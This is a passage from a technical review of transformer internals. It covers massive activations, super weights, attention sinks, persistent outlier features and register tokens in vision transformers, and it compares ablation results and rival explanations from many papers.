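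The massive channels in a model also share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in nearly fixed ratios. This is probably because, in these channels, $W_{\text{down}}$ has abnormally large entries for certain neurons whose $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel. If one such neuron dominates, $S_k$ is $D_{ki}$ times a matrix that is the same for every channel, and the ratios between massive values are ratios between entries of $W_{\text{down}}$. In Llama 2 7B, unusually large $S_k$ appear only in the step-up and step-down blocks.

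The weakest step is the assumption that SiLU is close to the identity. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, compared the vectors entering and leaving SiLU for first tokens in six models. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. They are 0.97 and 0.81 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the assumption fails there as a description of the whole block. The amplifier explanation may still hold, because the derivation requires SiLU to be close to the identity only for the few neurons that dominate the massive channels. A neuron with a strongly negative gate contributes almost nothing to the sum, and Mao and colleagues' own quadratic formula keeps only the neurons with positive gates.

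### Super weights

If a single neuron dominates, a massive value depends largely on one number in $W_{\text{down}}$. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found such numbers in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* and named them super weights. To locate one, they run a single prompt and look for a layer where both the input and the output of $W_{\text{down}}$ contain an extreme value. The position of the extreme input gives the weight's column, and the position of the extreme output gives its row. Most of the models they examined have at most three super weights.

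Llama-7B has one such weight, in its third layer. The team set it to zero and, for comparison, zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights instead.

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Average accuracy, seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Zero the 7,000 largest other weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Zero the super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Zero the super weight, restore the massive activation | 721 | 50.1% |

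Removing the super weight shrinks the massive activation by 75% and makes the model more likely to predict filler words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability. After the removal, the top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

Restoring the massive activation recovers, on average, only a little over two-fifths of the lost accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude that the weight also matters in other ways, which is plausible since it feeds the same channel at every token. But the average is a rough figure at best, because recovery varies strangely between benchmarks. Two return to their original scores to the second decimal, while accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, reaches only 12.8%, compared with 73.5% originally.

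The locations of super weights fit the amplifier account well. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight is in the second layer's feed-forward block, the step-up block in the table above. Its row, 2533, is one of the two massive channels. Its column, 7890, corresponds to a neuron that Mao and colleagues independently identified from the weights as one of two that dominate the block's output for spike tokens.

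It is less clear how many models have super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights at the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published for five models. Perplexity rose sharply in all five, from 13 to almost 48,000 in OLMo-1B. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights and found no measurable effect, which they take as evidence that not all models have super weights. But they picked those weights by size alone, and in Llama-7B some ordinary weights are larger than the super weight, so this method could miss one. The five models with no effect included LLaMA-3.2-1B, where Mao and colleagues find that a single neuron, number 1417, almost entirely controls the massive output. Zeroing that neuron's largest output weights would be a fairer test.

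### Why the first token triggers the amplifier

The amplifier responds only to tokens whose normalized vectors lie close to $s$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the first position of an input and checked whether it developed massive activations. In seven Llama and Qwen models, 98.4% to 99.9% of tokens developed them there, but the same tokens rarely did at later positions. Most of the tokens that didn't develop them at the first position are rare characters whose embeddings barely changed during training.

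The first position differs from all others because a token there can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is 1 in every head, whatever the queries and keys are, so the attention block reduces to a fixed matrix:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h_1) = \Big(\sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V\Big)\tilde h_1$$

Training can shape this matrix so that it turns first tokens towards $s$. A later token receives a mixture that changes with the context.

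This accounts for a reliable transformation, but different tokens put through the same matrix generally come out pointing in different directions. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how they converge in Llama 3.1 8B, with BOS removed so that the model couldn't simply recognize it. The circuit takes two layers:

1. In the first layer, attention leaves a mark on the first position, because only there does the output contain no mixture of other tokens.
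2. The feed-forward blocks pick up this mark and amplify it. Once the researchers subtract the output of one interfering head, the first tokens of different texts already form a cluster inside the first feed-forward block.
3. By the end of the second layer, the first position holds a very long vector that points in almost the same direction for every text.

To explain the mark, they model each value vector as a shared part plus a part specific to the token, $v_i = \alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,r_i$, where $u$ and $r_i$ have length 1 and the $r_i$ are random directions perpendicular to $u$. A head that puts weights $p_i$ on the tokens then has an output with an expected squared length of

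$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

At the first position the sum is 1, so the length is 1. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and attention spread evenly over ten tokens, the length falls to about 0.65, because the token-specific parts partly cancel. The measured length in Llama 3.1 8B also falls, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at token index 64.

This seems too weak to mark the first position on its own. At the second position the length is 0.82, only 6% shorter than at the first, yet the second token usually doesn't spike. The extra length is also all in the token-specific part, because in the model the shared part has length $\alpha$ at every position. A larger token-specific part can't by itself make different tokens converge, so the feed-forward blocks must do that. How they do it is only partly explained.

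The evidence that attending only to itself helps make a token a sink is stronger than the explanation of why it does. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2026), who turned a token in the middle of a text into a sink just by preventing it from attending to anything before it. The idea also fits the finding that Llama models have no first-position sink when they read one repeated token. Attention then averages identical values, so every position gets the output that normally only the first one gets.

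Full stops and newlines can develop massive activations by a route similar to the first token's. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of these delimiters point in nearly the same direction as the learned scale of the early normalization steps, which makes them unusually long after normalization. In several early heads, the delimiter therefore attends mostly to itself and ends up almost as isolated as a first token. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, however, report that first and later tokens reach high norms through different computational pathways. The two findings are compatible if the pathways start differently but end in the same amplifier.

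When Peng and colleagues removed BOS from Mistral-7B, the share of heads with a sink on the first position fell from 87% to 2%, while in Llama 3.1 8B it hardly changed from the third layer on. Mistral's first token still attends only to itself without BOS, so attending only to itself can't be enough to make the first token a sink in every model. Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral relies on BOS itself because it was trained with sliding-window attention, in which distant later tokens can't attend directly to the first one, but they leave testing this to future work. The sink may also have moved to another token. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that Mistral-7B's massive activations are at the first full stop without BOS and at BOS when it is added.

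### What normalization does to a massive value

Later blocks never read a value of 2,000 directly, because they normalize the stream first. Suppose a token in a 4,096-channel model has 2,000 in one channel, 1,000 in another and values of about 1 in the remaining 4,094. Its length is

$$\sqrt{2000^2 + 1000^2 + 4094} \approx 2237,$$

and normalization multiplies everything by $64/2237 \approx 0.0286$. The two large channels become about 57 and 29, and all the others shrink to about 0.03. In an ordinary token with values near 1 throughout, the length is already 64 and normalization changes almost nothing.

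Suppose a second token has the same two massive values but the opposite sign in all 4,094 other channels. Before the step-up block, the two tokens would have had almost nothing in common, but after it their cosine similarity is 0.998. Doubling both massive values wouldn't change much either, since the large channels would still be about 57 and 29 after normalization. The ratio between them does have to stay fixed, and the shared direction $s$ ensures that it does. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different spike tokens vary before the step-up block and have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

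A head computes its key from this near-constant vector, so the key is close to

$$k \approx 57\,w_a + 29\,w_b,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of the key matrix for the two massive channels. The head can learn queries that match this fixed key, and whenever nothing else scores higher, its attention goes there. (The value vector is nearly fixed for the same reason, so training can make it short.) In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations from the third layer on, immediately after the values appear. The scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, and the scores for the massive tokens are slightly positive, which is enough to win most of the softmax.

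The previous section left open whether a sink at a full stop could hold information about the text before it. In this example, the text-dependent channels make up about 3% of the normalized vector's length. A head whose weights ignored the two massive channels could still read the text-dependent ones, but at about a thirty-fifth of their usual strength.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

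As described earlier, different ablation methods gave conflicting results when Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B. The results for LLaMA2-13B follow the same pattern.

| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
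| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are for WikiText, and the result is the same on two other text collections. The researchers computed the means over 100 sequences from a different collection, so the replacement values contained no information about the test texts.

The mean test is strong evidence that the exact size of a massive value carries no information the model needs. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe these values as fixed biases, which are constants that the network adds regardless of the input. The result also fits the normalization example, in which large changes to the massive values hardly affect the input to later blocks.

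The zero test is harder to interpret. As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of median-sized values and saw no loss. But changing 0.2 to 0 is a far smaller intervention than changing 2,557 to 0, so the control mainly rules out the possibility that zeroing any four values would break the model. Normalization makes the difference larger. In the example above, zeroing the two massive channels cuts the vector's length from 2,237 to 64, so every other channel reaches the next block about 35 times stronger than usual. The later blocks lose their constant and also receive, at full strength, information about the token that is normally suppressed. Much of the damage is therefore probably what Li and Janson call spoofing, caused by an input that never occurred in training.

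Massive activations give attention heads a fixed key, so they meet the support criterion as well as the constancy and generality criteria. They therefore fit the definition of housekeeping more closely than anything considered so far. Meeting these criteria doesn't show that they are necessary, and researchers have trained models that have attention sinks but no massive activations.

### Rival accounts of where they come from

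Several papers from 2026 look for a simpler or deeper origin of massive activations than the quadratic amplifier. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) attributes them to one layer in each model, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. There, the first token has large values in the channels with the largest learned scales, so the normalization before the feed-forward block makes its vector much longer than the others. The feed-forward block then amplifies this vector into a massive activation.

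Part of the disagreement with Sun, Canziani and colleagues is only about where to count the learned scales. They merge the scales into $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, so they attribute to the feed-forward weights an effect that Shi and colleagues credit to normalization. The disagreement over the number of layers is substantive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two step-up blocks for Qwen2.5 7B, numbers 8 and 10, which belong to neighboring layers. "One decisive layer" describes many models well, but it isn't a general rule unless the second of those blocks turns out to be unimportant.

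Mao and colleagues trace the trigger to a single channel of the step-up block's input, which is channel 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, that channel has a value of 8.8 at the first token, while every other channel is below 2 in magnitude. They prove that if one channel's value $x$ grows large while the others stay fixed, the block's output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. For channel 894, that vector has the shape of the model's massive activations. When they fed the block random vectors, massive activations appeared if the largest value was in channel 894, but not if it was in either of two comparison channels.

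Even if a channel can trigger the amplifier, other things may trigger it too. To test how much the sink depends on channel 894, Mao and colleagues overwrote the channel at the first token in ten sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The first token normally receives 89% of the attention. Setting the channel to zero left the sink just as strong. The sink weakened only when they pushed the channel well below zero, and at −7.5 and lower the first token still received about 46%.

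Neither account fits this result well. If channel 894 alone controlled the sink, setting it to zero should have had an effect. If the output were just $\lambda(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$, a strongly negative value should have produced a massive activation again, because squaring removes the sign, but at −25 the massive activations were gone. A combination of the two accounts fits better. The trigger could be a direction that weights one channel heavily but also includes others, with SiLU shutting the neuron off when the total is negative. However, the test covers only one small model and one layer, and a sink that survives may not always be caused by a massive activation.

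Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, ask why training would produce such values at all, given that normalization discards their size. Their answer involves gradients, the signals that tell each part of the network how to change during training. If $g_t$ is the gradient arriving at a head's output at position $t$, then the gradient for the sink's value vector is

$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_t a_{ts}\, g_t.$$

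When most later tokens attend to the sink, their gradients add up there. In models with about 100 million and 300 million parameters, the researchers measured a sharp spike in the gradient at the first token. Passing backwards through normalization divides a gradient by roughly $\lVert h\rVert/\sqrt d$. In the worked example this factor is 2,237/64, or about 35, so a token with massive activations receives a much smaller gradient. On this account, massive activations develop because they reduce the large gradients that the sink causes.

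Peng and colleagues also start from the division by the vector's length, but they argue that a long vector keeps its direction stable while the weights change, which gives heads a dependable target during training. Both effects could operate at once.

Chen and Yao seem to reverse the order of cause and effect given in most of the other accounts because they describe a different process. In a trained model's forward pass, the massive activation comes first and heads use it to form the sink, but this doesn't show which of the two drove the other during training. The accounts do conflict over whether massive activations serve as a fixed key or as protection from gradients.

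Chen and Yao tested their view by training models in which each value vector $v$ is multiplied by

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C},$$

with $C$ a learned constant for each head. This weakens the gradients that flow back through short value vectors, such as those of sinks. The trained models kept their sinks and had smaller massive activations, as predicted.

But the same factor also scales the value vector in the forward pass, shrinking it to a tenth of its length when $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a ninth of $C$. The models can therefore make sink values very short more easily, and that alone might make massive activations less useful. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* gives some reason to think so. It argues that massive activations keep the content of sink tokens from mixing into other tokens, and reports that deleting the sink's value vector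 restores sinks even when massive activations are fully suppressed. A cleaner test of the gradient account would weaken only the backward signal and leave the forward values unchanged.

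## Outlier features that persist across tokens

Unlike massive activations, outlier features keep their large values across many tokens, so most blocks read them at most positions. They could support other computations, as massive activations do, or carry information about the text, or be a by-product of the training method. There is some evidence for all three, partly because different studies use the term "outlier features" for different channels.

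### The criterion and the first ablations

The thresholds in the *LLM.int8()* criterion (a magnitude of 6, in 25% of layers and at 6% of positions) are practical choices rather than a natural boundary. The researchers wanted to store models in 8-bit numbers, where one huge value stretches the scale so far that small values round to zero. They chose 6 because this rounding stopped harming the model once they kept every channel with values above 6 in 16-bit precision. They chose 25% and 6% so that the criterion would pick out a single channel in their smallest model.

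A model with 6.7 billion parameters produces about 150,000 outlier values on a text of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 73 per token, all in the same six channels. In most of these channels, the outliers keep the same sign. The most common outlier channel has quartiles of −44, −40 and −35, while ordinary channels usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. The outlier values are therefore fairly constant, but they occur at only about 75% of positions.

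The researchers then set the outlier features, at most seven channels in any model, to zero before the attention blocks. The largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20% on average, and perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random channels raised perplexity by only 0.1%. This control is as weak as the one for massive activations, because zeroing an ordinary value is a much smaller change than zeroing an outlier. Zeroing also removes a channel's constant part along with any information it carries, so we can't tell from this result which of the two the model needs.

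Even a perfectly constant channel could affect attention. It would add a fixed vector to every query, much as GPT-2's query bias does, so every position would favor the same keys. Its contribution to the keys would have no effect, because it would change every token's score by the same amount and cancel in the softmax.

### BERT and token frequency

A year earlier, *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) had identified outliers from a model's weights. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm that multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. In BERT-base, both numbers are unusually large in channels 308 and 381 in at least half the layers. Setting the scales and biases of these two channels to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 of about 110 million parameters, less than 0.0001%. The table shows the models' loss when predicting hidden words in Wikipedia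 text, including for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT that also has two outlier channels.

| Change | BERT-base loss | RoBERTa loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.99 |
| Disable two random channels | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| Disable the two outlier channels | 4.53 | 7.85 |

Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on separate language tasks and found that disabling both channels afterward lowered its score by 44 points on a test of sentence similarity and by 28 on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. When they disabled the channels before fine-tuning, no score fell by more than 2.9 points. Other channels can apparently take over, but this is weak evidence because they note that even a randomly initialized BERT learns these tasks fairly well.

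*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) linked the same two channels to word frequency. Tokens that occur more often in the training data tend to have larger values in these channels. This trend is clearest in the early layers for channel 308 and in the middle layers for channel 381. Tokens with large values in these channels also tend to receive more attention from all other positions. In an example from the tenth layer, nearly every token attended to separators and punctuation, and disabling the channels removed this pattern.

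Clark and colleagues had interpreted attention to separators as a no-op, so the channels may help heads do nothing, which would meet the support criterion. But the channels fail the constancy criterion if their values reflect how common the current token is. Puccetti and colleagues tested whether token frequency causes the outliers by training a smaller BERT on three versions of the same text.

| Training text | MNLI accuracy | After disabling the most damaging outlier |
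|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many frequent tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Replacing frequent tokens almost eliminated the effect, as expected if token frequency causes the outliers. It also scrambled the text and produced a worse model, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain the result. Having fewer separators increased the damage from 13 points to 32, although it should have reduced the damage if frequent separators caused the outliers. They suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one. The difference could also be due to chance, since there was only one training run per condition. Puccetti and colleagues also found outlier channels in a vision transformer. Image patches don't come from a vocabulary,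 so word frequency can't be the whole explanation.

### How a few channels dominate cosine similarity

Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge whether a model represents two words in similar ways. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split it into one contribution per channel:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Because each term is a product of two values, a channel that is ten times larger than the others in both vectors contributes a hundred times as much. Suppose three tokens have these five-channel vectors, with an outlier in the first channel:

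- $a = (10, 1, -1, 1, -1)$
- $b = (10, -1, 1, 1, 1)$
- $c = (2, 1, -1, 1, -1)$

| Pair | All five channels | Without the first channel |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.94 | −0.50 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Tokens $a$ and $c$ are identical in every ordinary channel, yet $a$ appears closer to $b$ than to $c$ because the outlier varies between tokens. If its value were 10 for all three, it would push both similarities towards 1 but leave their order unchanged.

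In two late layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019, a single channel accounts for over 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one channel changes the similarities between tokens so much that the new values explain less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

The channels that dominate similarity don't necessarily have the most effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one channel at a time in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant channels hardly changed the predictions. This is compatible with the severe damage Kovaleva and colleagues found in BERT, because they disabled the channels in every layer, and disabling them in the last layer alone had little effect.

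The remedy is to standardize each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities then agree better with human judgments of word meaning in almost every layer, and late layers that had seemed to lose word meaning do about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone isn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the outliers there vary too much.

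Some of these channels may really contain massive activations, since they respond strongly to full stops and the first position. The distortion also differs greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

### A default preference for frequent words

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied what outlier channels encode in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a channel as an outlier if its median size across 50,000 pieces of text was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model has 4 to 38 such channels. Most of them are not outliers in earlier layers, so they are probably not the channels that *LLM.int8()* describes.

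The logit of a token $w$ is a sum over channels, so it splits into a part from the outlier channels $O$ and a part from the rest:

$$\text{logit}_w = \sum_{i\in O} U_{wi}h_i + \sum_{i\notin O} U_{wi}h_i$$

Here $h$ is the final vector and $U$ is the matrix that turns it into token scores. The researchers zeroed one part or the other in Pythia-12B, an open language model.

| Channels kept | Accuracy on the next token | Distinct tokens predicted |
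|---|---|---|
| All 5,120 | 43.0% | 7,504 |
| All except the 36 outliers | 34.3% | 11,116 |
| Only the 36 outliers | 4.7% | 195 |

With only the outlier channels, the model predicts "the" in almost a third of cases. Even when the full model predicts "States", these channels add about 5 to the logit of "the", about as much as when the model predicts one of the words they favor. The other channels outweigh this contribution when a different word fits the context.

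These channels pass the constancy test, at least in their effect on the output, but fail the support test because they act on the output directly rather than by helping other parts work. Word frequency is also something the model has learned about language. The channels are therefore better described as storing input-independent task information than as doing housekeeping. Mean ablation would miss most of this information for the same reason it misses constant housekeeping.

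The pattern holds in five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outliers lowers accuracy by less than half a point. In Stable-12B, removing them lowers accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2%, but the model then predicts fewer distinct tokens instead of more.

BERT seems to show the opposite effect, since Puccetti and colleagues found that it predicts frequent words more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues think the different architectures and definitions may explain the conflict. The size of the intervention could matter too, because disabling channels in every layer impairs BERT's use of context, and a model that can't use context does best by guessing common words.

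### Constants and rescaling

*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes closer to describing maintenance. It examines LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. The model's channel 3848 has large values at every position, up to five times as large as the next-largest outlier. Removing it makes the model repeat tokens in a loop whatever the prompt, whereas removing the largest channel in Llama-3.1-8B reduces accuracy only slightly. The paper compares channel 3848 to a learned constant bias. That would fit its presence at every position, but removing the channel also removes any information it carries, and the repetition could come from that loss instead.

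*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers work together with normalization to rescale the other channels. Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels with values near 1. Raising one of them to 64 increases the vector's length from 64 to about 90.5, so normalization shrinks the others to about 0.71. According to the paper, removing outliers harms the model, but adding explicit gates to do the rescaling reduces the outliers without loss of performance. This is good evidence that rescaling is one of their functions, though the paper doesn't explain why models need it. An outlier must vary between tokens to scale some down more than others, so a channel could do this maintenance and still fail the constancy test.

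### Training choices that prevent outliers

*LLM.int8()* reported that outlier features spread suddenly as models get larger, from about 65% of layers in a 6-billion-parameter model to all layers in a 6.7-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model is GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and the larger one is from Meta, so the two differ in more than size.

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, kept the architecture fixed and trained 6-billion-parameter models while varying weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), the limit on gradient size and the 16-bit number format. None of these models has outlier features by the standard criterion, and neither do the models they trained fully, the largest of which has 52 billion parameters. Storing that model in 8-bit numbers left its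 average accuracy on eight tasks almost unchanged, at 77.4% compared with 77.3%.

Whether these models lack outliers depends on the threshold. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered it from 6 to 4.2, one 6-billion-parameter variant had six outlier features and the others still had none. That variant used low weight decay and fp16, a number format with a narrower range than bf16. When they instead counted values more than four standard deviations above a token's mean, the fully trained 6-billion-parameter model had seven outlier features. Their results show that size alone doesn't produce very large outliers, but smaller ones may well remain.

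He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, avoid a fixed threshold by using kurtosis, which measures how unevenly activity is spread over the channels:

$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\big)^2}$$

Here $s_j$ is the typical size (root mean square) of channel $j$. Kurtosis is 1 if all channels are equally large and $d$ if one channel holds everything. The team found two main ways to reduce it:

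- **Removing the usual normalization layers.** They scaled down what each block adds to the residual stream and limited the attention scores in another way. At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis stayed below 10, compared with over 600 in a standard model, and the loss was about the same.
- **Changing the optimizer**, the rule that updates the weights. The usual one, Adam, gives every weight its own step size. SOAP does the same after rotating the weights into a different set of axes. In a standard model with 125 million parameters, switching to SOAP cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.4 to 14.8.

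The activation function also affects how strong the outliers are. *PowLU* (2026) reports weaker outlier channels in 7.9-billion-parameter models after replacing SwiGLU, the gated function in Llama's feed-forward blocks.

Transformers can work well without extreme outlier features, which supports the view that these features are a by-product of training. BERT may have developed its outliers only because of how it was trained, but the trained model depends on them.

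Low kurtosis also doesn't prove that whatever the outliers did has disappeared. He and colleagues derive an identity for a matrix $X$ of activations, with $n$ tokens as rows and $d$ channels as columns, scaled so that the average squared value is 1:

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}(X^{\top}X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^{\top})_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right-hand side grows as the tokens' vectors become more alike, for example because they all contain the same large constant. On the left-hand side, that constant can appear as high kurtosis or as correlations between channels. Rotating the axes moves it from the kurtosis term to the correlation term without changing the right-hand side. A model trained with SOAP could therefore still contain a large shared constant, spread over many channels where a search for outliers would miss it. Consistent with this, He and colleagues report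 that the link between kurtosis and token similarity depends on the kind of optimizer.

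## Register tokens in vision transformers

Vision transformers also produce a few tokens with very large values, but these tokens seem to hold information about the image. A vision transformer's tokens are the patches of an image plus a CLS token, whose final vector serves as a summary of the image. Any patch can collect information from the entire input, unlike the first token of a language model.

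### Background patches with very large norms

Darcet and colleagues studied DINOv2, a family of image models that Meta trained without labels. In the largest version, which has 40 layers, most patch tokens leave the last layer with a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% have one above 150. These high-norm patches usually lie in plain background and closely resemble their neighbors. Their norms begin to stand out around layer 15, and only after about a third of training. Of the six model sizes the team compared, only the three largest have them.

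To see what these tokens hold, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict one kind of information from a single token's vector.

| Linear probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Object class, ImageNet (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

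The high-norm patches have lost much of their local detail and gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that a large model learns to recognize patches that add little information and reuses their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes support the storage claim well, but they don't show retrieval, because a probe can find information that the model never uses later.

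In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) instead attribute the problem to training. They argue that because the training signal describes images only coarsely and attention connects all patches, the model learns a shortcut in which irrelevant background patches represent the whole scene. This would explain why background patches contain global information, but the large norms probably need a separate explanation.

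### How added registers take over

Darcet and colleagues' remedy is to give the model spare tokens, so that it doesn't have to sacrifice patches:

1. Add a few register tokens to the input, usually four. Each starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image.
2. Train the model from scratch. The registers pass through every layer and exchange information with the patches and the CLS token.
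3. After the last layer, discard the registers and use the CLS and patch tokens as usual.

The training objective does not specify how the model should use the registers, but the high norms and the global information both move from the patches to the registers. In a model without registers, a probe on a high-norm patch identifies aircraft types with 73.3% accuracy. In a model with one register, a probe on the register reaches 71.1%. Probes on ordinary patches reach about 15% in both models. Ordinary patches also keep their local detail, with position accuracy of 66.3% without registers and 65.8% with four. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation.

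The gains are small on most tasks. In DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy rises from 84.3% to 84.8%, and a standard score for labeling every pixel rises from 46.6 to 47.9. The gain is large for LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patches with each other. Its success rate on one photo collection rises from 35.3% to 55.4%. High-norm patches would disrupt such comparisons, much as outlier channels distort cosine similarity between words.

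OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, drops slightly on the same test with registers, from 38.8% to 37.1%. For this model the team ran LOST on the value vectors, where the high-norm patches don't stand out even without registers. The value matrix apparently filters out the directions in which these patches are large, as one would expect if they are attention sinks, which attract attention but contribute little.

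Registers have since become a common design choice. Meta's DINOv3 includes them, and *ViT-5* (2026), a proposal for an updated vision transformer, gives them their own position encoding.

### Register neurons

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) traces the high norms to individual neurons. In a version of OpenCLIP, the norms jump after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and fewer than 10 of that block's neurons have consistently large activations at the affected patches. In the 300-million-parameter DINOv2, the jump comes at layer 17 and involves fewer than 25 neurons. The output weights of these "register neurons" are unusually large in certain channels, as they are in the feed-forward blocks that create massive activations in Llama.

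The team identifies the register neurons by averaging each neuron's activation at high-norm patches over many images and taking the top few. To move the high norms to any chosen token, it copies each register neuron's largest activation to that token and sets the neuron's activation to zero at all others. The chosen token acquires the high norm and attracts the CLS token's attention. The same procedure with random neurons doesn't work, even with equally large activations.

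Moving high norms onto an image patch appears to erase the patch's content. Writing a false label on an object fools OpenAI's CLIP in 50.5% of cases. Moving the high norms onto the text cuts this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text (7.6%).

If the chosen token is an extra blank one, it becomes a register without retraining. The table compares these test-time registers with trained ones in the 300-million-parameter DINOv2.

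| Measure | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Pixel labeling score | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth estimation error | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Object discovery | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |

The test-time register provides almost all the benefit. It also collects global information, although it starts as a vector of zeros. A probe on it reaches 84.5% on ImageNet, compared with 83.1% for a trained register and 73.3% for a patch in the middle of the image.

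Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that this information may not matter much. Setting OpenCLIP's register neurons to zero, without moving their output elsewhere, cuts ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. When the researchers then gave each attention head one extra key and value, fixed at the average that a test-time register produces over 1,000 images, accuracy returned to 71.3%. A constant with no information about the current image can therefore replace everything the high-norm tokens contribute to this task, which makes them look like housekeeping in this model.

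### Which vision transformers are affected

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the original experiments on more models. They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 but found that model size alone doesn't determine whether high-norm patches appear. Small versions of OpenCLIP and of DeiT3, which is trained on labeled images, have these patches, but the two smallest DINOv2 models they examined and the original DINO do not.

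They also trained probes on ordinary and high-norm tokens from six models.

| Model | Object class, ordinary | Object class, high-norm | Position, ordinary | Position, high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 50.0% | 68.3% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| DINOv2-S | 55.6% | 57.0% | 28.1% | 19.2% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
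| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% | 37.8% | 100% |

"High-norm" here means the top 2% in each model, so even DINOv2-S has some by definition, and there the difference in object class nearly vanishes. The extra global information shows up clearly in the three standard models that really have outliers. The loss of position information does not, because in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M even ordinary patches barely encode position. (High-norm patches in both models do hold less detail about their own pixels.)

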